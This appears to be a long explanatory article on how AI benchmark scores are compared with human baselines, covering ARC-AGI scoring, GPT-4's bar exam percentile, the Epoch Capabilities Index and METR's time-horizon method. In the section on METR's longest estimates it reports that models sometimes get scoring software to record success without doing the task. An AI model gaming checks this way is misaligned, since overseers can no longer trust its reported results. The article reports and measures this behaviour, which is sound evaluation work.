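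The human scores on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Policy Lab's list also gives 77% for Mechanical Turk workers. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The higher score was above that of the crowd workers and well below those of the two testers. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different subsets of tasks, but whether o3 had reached "human level" clearly depended on which people it was compared with.

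For the second version, the foundation ran a proper study with 407 people, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Participants attended 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150 plus $5 per task solved. A task stayed under consideration only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts. Each task in the final sets was solved by at least two people, which is what the claim that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark means. The average success rate was lower, at 75% of attempts when averaged by task and 66% of all individual grids attempted. Looking at a task for five seconds or less didn't count as an attempt.

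The study found no clear relationship between participants' results and their occupation, mathematical background or programming skill. This finding helps the foundation's case, because the choice of whom to recruit should then matter less here than on GPQA.

The third version uses games instead of grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and a limit of 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it, and for many games six or more did.

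To set the human action count for a level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it and takes the upper median, which is the third-best result out of four or five. If that person needed *h* actions and the AI system needed *a*, the system's score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%. Because the score squares the ratio of human to system actions, a system that finishes every level but uses 26% more actions than the human baseline scores 63%.

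An average member of the public would therefore score below 100%. For example, if five of ten people finish a single-level game in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions and the other five give up, the baseline is 30 actions. The formula gives the three fastest people 100%, the next 56% and the last 25%. Those who gave up get zero. The average for all ten people is 38%, even though their results set the baseline for 100%.

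This scoring suits the foundation's purpose, which is to show that people with no preparation can solve each game and to measure how efficiently a machine does the same. But the published figures don't include the average score of everyone who tried the games, so comparing GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness with "humans: 100%" doesn't show that the model does worse than an ordinary person.

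### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Some developers report a model's percentile on a real exam instead of measuring a human baseline. The best-known example is from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and said it had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many people repeated this as "the 90th percentile".

Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that a figure near the 90th percentile matched data from the February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez then estimated the percentile of the same GPT-4 score in other groups.

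| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at a July sitting | Below the 69th percentile | About the 48th |
| First-time candidates | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

The model's answers are the same in every row. The last group makes such a difference because it excludes the candidates who failed. Suppose 73 of 100 first-time candidates pass, and the model does better than 62 of the 100. It has then beaten all 27 who failed but only 35 of the 73 who passed, which puts it at the 48th percentile among those who passed.

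Which row is right depends on the claim. First-time candidates are the right group for judging whether GPT-4 could do as well as a typical law graduate. If the claim is about lawyers, the closest group is those who passed. Compared with them, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays, the part of the exam most like legal work. Some of these estimates are approximate because Martínez had to make statistical assumptions. The February group is hard to defend for either purpose.

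### What a baseline should report, and what it costs

Less famous benchmarks have these problems too. The Policy Lab cites a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper in which Wei and colleagues argue that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They recommend a checklist for researchers who collect such scores. The Policy Lab had the same difficulty with its own list, where most groups of people had only two to four scores each, from studies with very different sample sizes, incentives and time limits.

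*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a separate standard for describing tests of chemical and biological knowledge in the reports that developers publish with new models. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and justify the human figure if it isn't an average or the same statistic as the model's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference.

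Epoch AI's account of its competition does well by these criteria. The MMLU estimate has no participants to describe, but its paper says so and explains the method. The 90% figure for Humanity's Last Exam would meet none of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developer reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many of the details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

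Researchers can defend rough baselines by pointing out that good ones are expensive. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, the basic fees for 515 sessions came to between $59,000 and $77,000, even though the participants needed no qualifications. Specialists cost more and are harder to find. Paying three experts $100 an hour to spend an hour each on every question in Humanity's Last Exam would cost $750,000, more than the $500,000 prize pool the organisers offered for writing the questions. The organisers would also have to find three willing experts in each of more than a hundred subjects.

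A cheaper baseline can still be useful, as Epoch AI says of its own competition. How useful it is depends on how far the model's score is from the human one. In 2023, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond was so far below every available expert figure that a better study wouldn't have changed the conclusion. The FrontierMath competition didn't show whether o4-mini was better than the teams, since the model's 22% fell between their average and their combined score. But a model that scored 90% on the same problems under the same conditions would clearly have beaten them by either measure.

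People announce "expert level" just when a model's score passes the human figure, but a rough baseline is least able to support that claim when the two scores are close. It is more honest to report the human score as a range. For GPQA Diamond, developers could have given the expert score as 70% to 81%. For the three months between the release of o1-preview and the first o3 score, the accurate description would have been that OpenAI's best published result was within that range.

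## Putting people and models on one capability scale

Experts score 70% to 81% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. This range doesn't show how the same experts would compare with a model on another test, and it can't be used to track progress once every new model scores above 90%. Any single benchmark has these limits. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

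*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale that gives each model a single number. Google DeepMind funded the work and collaborated on it with Epoch AI, which now publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then placed groups of people on the scale and concluded that models had overtaken "domain experts" in May 2025.

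### From a score to a capability

The method borrows from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, much as chess puzzles can have ratings on the same scale as chess players. The expected score is

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is the score as a fraction, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when all the questions are about equally hard. Such a benchmark separates models near that level well and all other models badly. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains the trade-off: a wider spread of questions covers more models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results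 are noisier.

Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a single score implies:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, for ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks), but a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Suppose a model scores 80% on ARC-AGI. Then *s* / (1 − *s*) is 4, its natural logarithm is 1.39, and dividing by 0.21 gives 6.6. Adding this to the difficulty gives an implied capability of 152. The same score on WeirdML implies about 163, because with a lower slope a model has to be much further above the difficulty level to reach 80%.

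Benchmark scores near 100% are a poor guide to capability. On ARC-AGI, a score of 97% implies an ECI of 162, and 99% implies 167. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so those two percentage points represent more than four months of progress. Going from 50% to 52% adds only 0.4 ECI points. Faulty questions also distort high scores. If 5% of the answer key were wrong, the formula would give even a perfect model an ECI of only 159.

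Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so researchers estimate them together with the capabilities, using models that took more than one test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model B scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. If every slope is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the test's difficulty. B is therefore 2 units above A, and the hard test is 4 units above the easy one. B never took the easy test, but the formula predicts that it would score 98%.

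Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer find the values that bring predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

The numbers have no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that only comparisons between models are meaningful. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as reference points. For example, o1-mini lies about halfway between GPT-4 and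 GPT-5. This helps people who have used all three, but it doesn't relate the scale to human skill.

### Groups of people as test takers

The Policy Lab entered each group of people into the data as if it were another model, using published human scores as its results. "Average humans" are mostly crowd workers. "Skilled generalists" have advanced education in a field other than the tested one, "domain experts" have doctoral or professional training in the tested field, and "top performers" are people such as olympiad medallists. A committee's score comes from a majority vote or a team.

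| Group | Capability | Human scores used | Models reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | No date given |
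| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH level 5 90% | October 2027 (projected) |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the database at the time, had a capability of 2.81 in this analysis, higher than a single expert's and just below a committee's. The original paper gave 2.65 because it used a different set of benchmarks and a different zero point from the Lab's.

The dates come from a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each time. Even the past dates are estimates of when the trend crossed each level, so no particular model beat a group of experts in May 2025. The line rises by about 0.8 units a year. The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last crossing, but this leaves out uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale. If their true level were half a unit higher or lower, the date would move by about seven months.

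One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models can't have overtaken them in any ordinary sense. The Lab replied that its levels describe accuracy on closed-ended test questions, and that passing a level doesn't mean a model can replace those people at work. But the names of the levels suggest that it does, and people who quote the dates can easily leave out the qualification.

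### How little data the human levels rest on

Most groups have only two to four scores. If the groups were AI models, only the skilled generalists would have met the original paper's requirement of more than three benchmarks. None would qualify for today's ECI, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Some of the entries aren't ordinary test results either. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the combined score of all eight teams. Its 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks, is how often experts agreed with one another. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate.

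The forecast depends most on the top performers' position, which is based on two scores of 90%. One comes from a single olympiad medallist and the other from a top player of GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. Ho and colleagues name GeoBench as one of the benchmarks their formula predicts badly, since Google's Gemini models do better on it than their overall capability suggests and several Claude models do worse. Basing a forecast date on GeoBench would therefore be risky.

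One person can also belong to more than one group. A chemist with a doctorate counts as a domain expert (2.54) on chemistry questions and as a skilled generalist (1.54) on biology questions. A model gets one value for all subjects, so a model at 2.54 matches a set of specialists who each answer only in their own field. No individual could match that set. But an employer who needs a chemist doesn't care how well the chemist knows biology.

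### Why average people came out above experts

Before fitting the scale, the Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the visual test VPCT, because they are easy for people but have been hard for models. When it included them, average humans came out as more capable than both skilled generalists and domain experts.

A calculation with Epoch AI's values for ARC-AGI shows how this happens. Crowd workers scored 77% on the benchmark, which implies a capability of 151 on the ECI scale, slightly above GPT-5. A panel of people scored 98%, which implies 164. Both capability figures are rough, because people and models may have attempted different tasks. On MMLU, however, crowd workers did little better than guessing. No single capability fits both the ARC-AGI and MMLU results, so the fitted value is a compromise. Most of the average humans' scores came from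 tests that people find easy.

The formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, which depends almost entirely on how models perform because models supply nearly all the data. A puzzle that most models fail therefore counts as hard, and people who find it trivial receive high ability ratings. Experts' ratings did not get this boost because hardly anyone had recorded experts' scores on those puzzles.

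The Lab tested how much of this was due to missing data. Wherever average humans had scored above 90%, it assumed generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, but average humans still came out higher than they should. The Lab suspects missing data also explains the rest of the problem, because it had no scores for average humans on the hardest tests.

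More data could well correct the order of the human groups, since experts probably do at least as well as crowd workers on easy puzzles. But it can't correct the order of people and models, because when each test taker has a single capability value, whoever has the higher value must have the higher expected score on every benchmark. A model that beats crowd workers on MMLU but loses to them on ARC-AGI breaks that rule.

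Removing the eight benchmarks avoids the contradiction, and the Lab says clearly that its results cover only technical and scientific skills. But those eight include many of the tests on which people had the greatest advantage, so the claimed May 2025 crossing applies to the kind of question that models are comparatively good at.

### One dominant factor among models

A single number works much better for comparing models only with each other. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. Their estimate of the rate of progress also barely changed when they dropped benchmarks at random. They did find differences between companies. Claude models tend to be better at coding, and worse at tasks with images, than their overall capability predicts.

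Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* examined the question with data from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting each effort setting of a model separately. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, a terminal-based computing test and two tests of customer-service tasks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

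Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. The statistical rule he had chosen in advance supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks didn't form their own. They did group together in the three-factor version, but he treats that result as exploratory.

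He then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%, a small improvement but more than would be expected by chance. Using several factors worked better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single average worked better with methods based on decision trees.

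Three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by a slightly larger average margin than for the economic ones. This is evidence that the economic benchmarks don't measure a distinct "economic ability", and it supports publishing separate scores alongside an overall index. A buyer loses little by using one number for a first impression of a model, but for a particular task, the closest benchmarks or Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are more useful.

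A dominant factor doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Newer models tend to be better at everything because companies improve their coding, science and tool use at the same time, so those skills would rise together across models even if they were separate. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend reduced that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real change.

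People acquire skills differently from models. Ten years of training in chemistry makes someone much better at chemistry and hardly affects how they solve visual puzzles. All of Zhu's test takers were models, so his results support comparing models on a single scale but not putting people on it.

### Four scales instead of one

The Policy Lab's own follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), rates every model and human group on four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for how much each ability counts. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities and can't fall below what a test taker would get by guessing. A model can now be above people in one ability and below them in another. The Lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

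| Skill | Best models in late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | None needed |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | About level with skilled generalists | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |
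| Legacy question answering | Below people, but untested on recent models | None |

When capability is measured on a single scale, models passed domain experts in May 2025. Using four scales instead shows that models passed experts long ago on scientific questions but still had not reached them on puzzles more than a year after May 2025. Even the scientific result covers less than its name suggests. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, domain experts scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%, but the Lab thinks such tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.

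The four-skill version predicts held-out scores much better than a single index does, but it needs more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark have a score. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills. The Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and assumed that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the sensible order of the human groups is now partly an input to the analysis.

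Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In the other six, the best models have probably overtaken average people on abstract puzzles, but in these four they are still behind. These four runs also place people lower on long tasks, so models would soon pass every group there. Both placements fit the recorded scores equally well. The most direct way to decide between them is to measure human performance better, especially on long tasks, where the human levels depend on a handful of measurements.

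## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had too few human results on long tasks to establish firmly whether people did better or worse than the models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. It hires skilled people to do tasks, times them, and uses their time as the unit for measuring models.

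A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take skilled people. The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to METR figures in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these times refer to human work, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

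### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Each task has to be a single connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

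Several skilled people then attempt each task, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours. The model attempts the same task several times (about eight in the original study, six now), and software marks each run as a success or failure. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance.

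The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula, with ln *h* as the capability and ln *t* as the difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR bases it on how long people take to do the task. METR's scale therefore has a unit that anyone can understand, provided that human time is a good guide to how difficult tasks are for models.

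### What the curve implies for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points are enough to work out the slope. Rearranging the formula gives

*β* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / ln(*h* / *t*)

At an 80% success rate, the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) are 4, and their natural logarithm is 1.386. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.37. Dividing 1.386 by 2.37 gives a slope of 0.585, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The same curve gives a task length for any other success rate.

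| Success rate | Task length on the curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Calculated from the slope |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Calculated from the slope |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Calculated from the slope |

The seven-second estimate is too uncertain to show that Opus 4.5 is 99% reliable only on tasks that short. It depends heavily on the 80% horizon. If that were 54 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would be 67 seconds, ten times as long. The curve also fits worst for tasks of about that length, because the models' success rates jump between tasks that take people less than a minute and longer ones.

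METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time reliably. Broken tasks would also matter much more, since a faulty scoring rule on one task in fifty could keep every model below 99%.

### How fast the horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a revised set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and compared the doubling times.

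| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the oldest models, the first row uses the original estimates in both columns because METR didn't retest them. The choice of starting year makes a large difference to projections. Projecting one year ahead at the growth rate since 2024 gives a horizon 2.5 times as long as using the rate since 2023.

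Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's result. But the change of tasks in 2026 also affected the growth rate. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures aren't final.

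### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new task set as "nearly saturated".

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

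Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. A model sometimes gets the scoring software to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them, and their decisions can change the longest estimates greatly. In June 2026, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, an increase that would take more than a year at one doubling every 89 days.

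METR released a new version in November 2026, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from another news outlet, The Information, so they are less certain than METR's own tables. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January rates for models since 2023 and since 2024.

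### Whose time METR measures

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions as the AI agents and usually know nothing about the project beforehand. METR therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their own job.

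Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios applied to the tasks behind Opus 4.5's horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between 16 and 58 minutes. The model could then save hours for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but much less time for one with an experienced maintainer.

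Unsuccessful attempts bias the times in the other direction, because only successes count towards a task's length. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, or 51%. Suppose four people try a task, two finish after two and eight hours, and the other two give up after ten. METR would record four hours, although half the group would have needed more than ten. The recorded length is too short, which makes the models' horizons too short as well.

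METR asks its contractors to work as quickly as they can, but hourly pay may give them little reason to hurry, and a bonus for speed may lead them to abandon a task that is going badly. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the whole benchmark depends on a very small and biased group of METR's peers.

If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor and the doubling time is still correct. An error that varies with task length is worse, because it changes the apparent rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. This programming benchmark uses estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who already knows the code. Compared with contractors' actual times, the estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' horizons too short. The horizon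 seemed to double about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

### Messier tasks and other fields

Real work is usually less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no plateau on the messier ones.

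This is useful evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tidy problems, but the test covers a narrow range of messiness. Software scores every task, and none involves working with other people. METR later found that AI agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

The November 2026 version has some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks can't establish a general limit, but both are closer to choosing a research direction than to fixing a bug with a known test.

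METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on benchmarks from other fields, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, though the data were often less reliable than METR's own. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours in one field and six minutes in another. If both horizons double every four months, the second will take more than two years to reach ten hours.

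### Experts and agents with the same budget

Seven tasks in METR's original set came from its earlier benchmark RE-Bench, which consists of research engineering problems in machine learning. These tasks have graded scores, so researchers can compare how much people and AI agents achieve in a given time. In the 2024 RE-Bench paper, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

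Those agents used 2024 models, so the crossing point of about eight hours is out of date. The comparison still shows that whether an agent is "better than an expert" can depend on how much time each is given. The agents produced and tested ideas quickly, while the experts gained more from additional time.

METR has since made a similar comparison in dollars, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tried this on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, it calculated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

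Six AI models then worked on the project with up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and the agents started from a version that people had already improved about 77 times. Even so, agents again did better on small budgets than on large ones. The contributors also said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and a single timed task with a known solution largely leaves out that time.

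### Minutes or percentages

Supporters say the main advantage of human time is that people know what it means. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. A manager can picture a five-hour programming task more easily than an ECI of 150 or a score of 60% on questions that earlier models failed. Human time also puts GPT-2 and o3 on one scale, although no ordinary benchmark could separate both of them from their contemporaries. When models complete nearly all the tasks, researchers can add longer ones and keep the same unit, if they can afford to time people doing them.

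The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted flexible curves, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. The curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

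A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and most of that rise was in the flat stretch. The later rise from 40 minutes to several hours needed a larger gain in ability, so this criticism makes the recent progress look more impressive. The criticism also gives another reason to doubt the slope for Opus 4.5, because its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is in the flat stretch too.

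Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR's 80% horizons partly answer this objection. In the original study, they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If the two keep doubling at about the same rate, a model will reach 80% on tasks of a given length a fairly constant time after the first model reaches 50%. With a fivefold difference and a doubling time of 131 days, the delay is about ten months. Nobody has measured the delay for the reliability that a bank or hospital needs.

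How useful a 50% success rate is also depends on how the failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tracker. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns to recognise the first group can delegate those tasks with some confidence. Retrying helps less than it would if every task had an even chance of success, in which case three attempts would solve 87.5% of them. If only the mixed third has even odds, three attempts solve about 62.5% of all the tasks.

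The figures for real work are much lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with estimates based on METR's graph and the ECI, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap is probably because the companies' staff know their own code and so work faster than METR's contractors. If they work 18 times as fast, that explains most of the gap at OpenAI, but if they work five times as fast, messier tasks and other causes would have to explain a remaining gap of more than sixfold.

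Duration may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. *Remote Labor Index* reports that duration doesn't always track difficulty in the freelance work it covers. Even within AI research, the type of task matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours in October 2026. When OpenAI grouped tasks by type, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Those types may also differ in length, but a 54-point gap is hard to attribute to length when doubling the length lowered the success rate by only 11 points.

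## Comparing AI output with paid professional work

METR scores its tasks with software, so it can only use work that a program can check. A client who orders a market report or an animation has to judge whether the result is good enough. Since 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks around that kind of judgement, using tasks that professionals are paid to do. According to Brand and Burnham, the best models' scores in February 2026 ranged from 4% on the Remote Labor Index to 74% on GDPval, with 30% on APEX-Agents.

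*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test, and *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a newer one from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table compares these tests with three others.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Length | Information the model gets | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work | About 7 hours for a person | Everything it needs | Professionals compare the AI's work with a person's |
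| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects that freelancers had sold | 29 hours for a person | Everything it needs | People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good |
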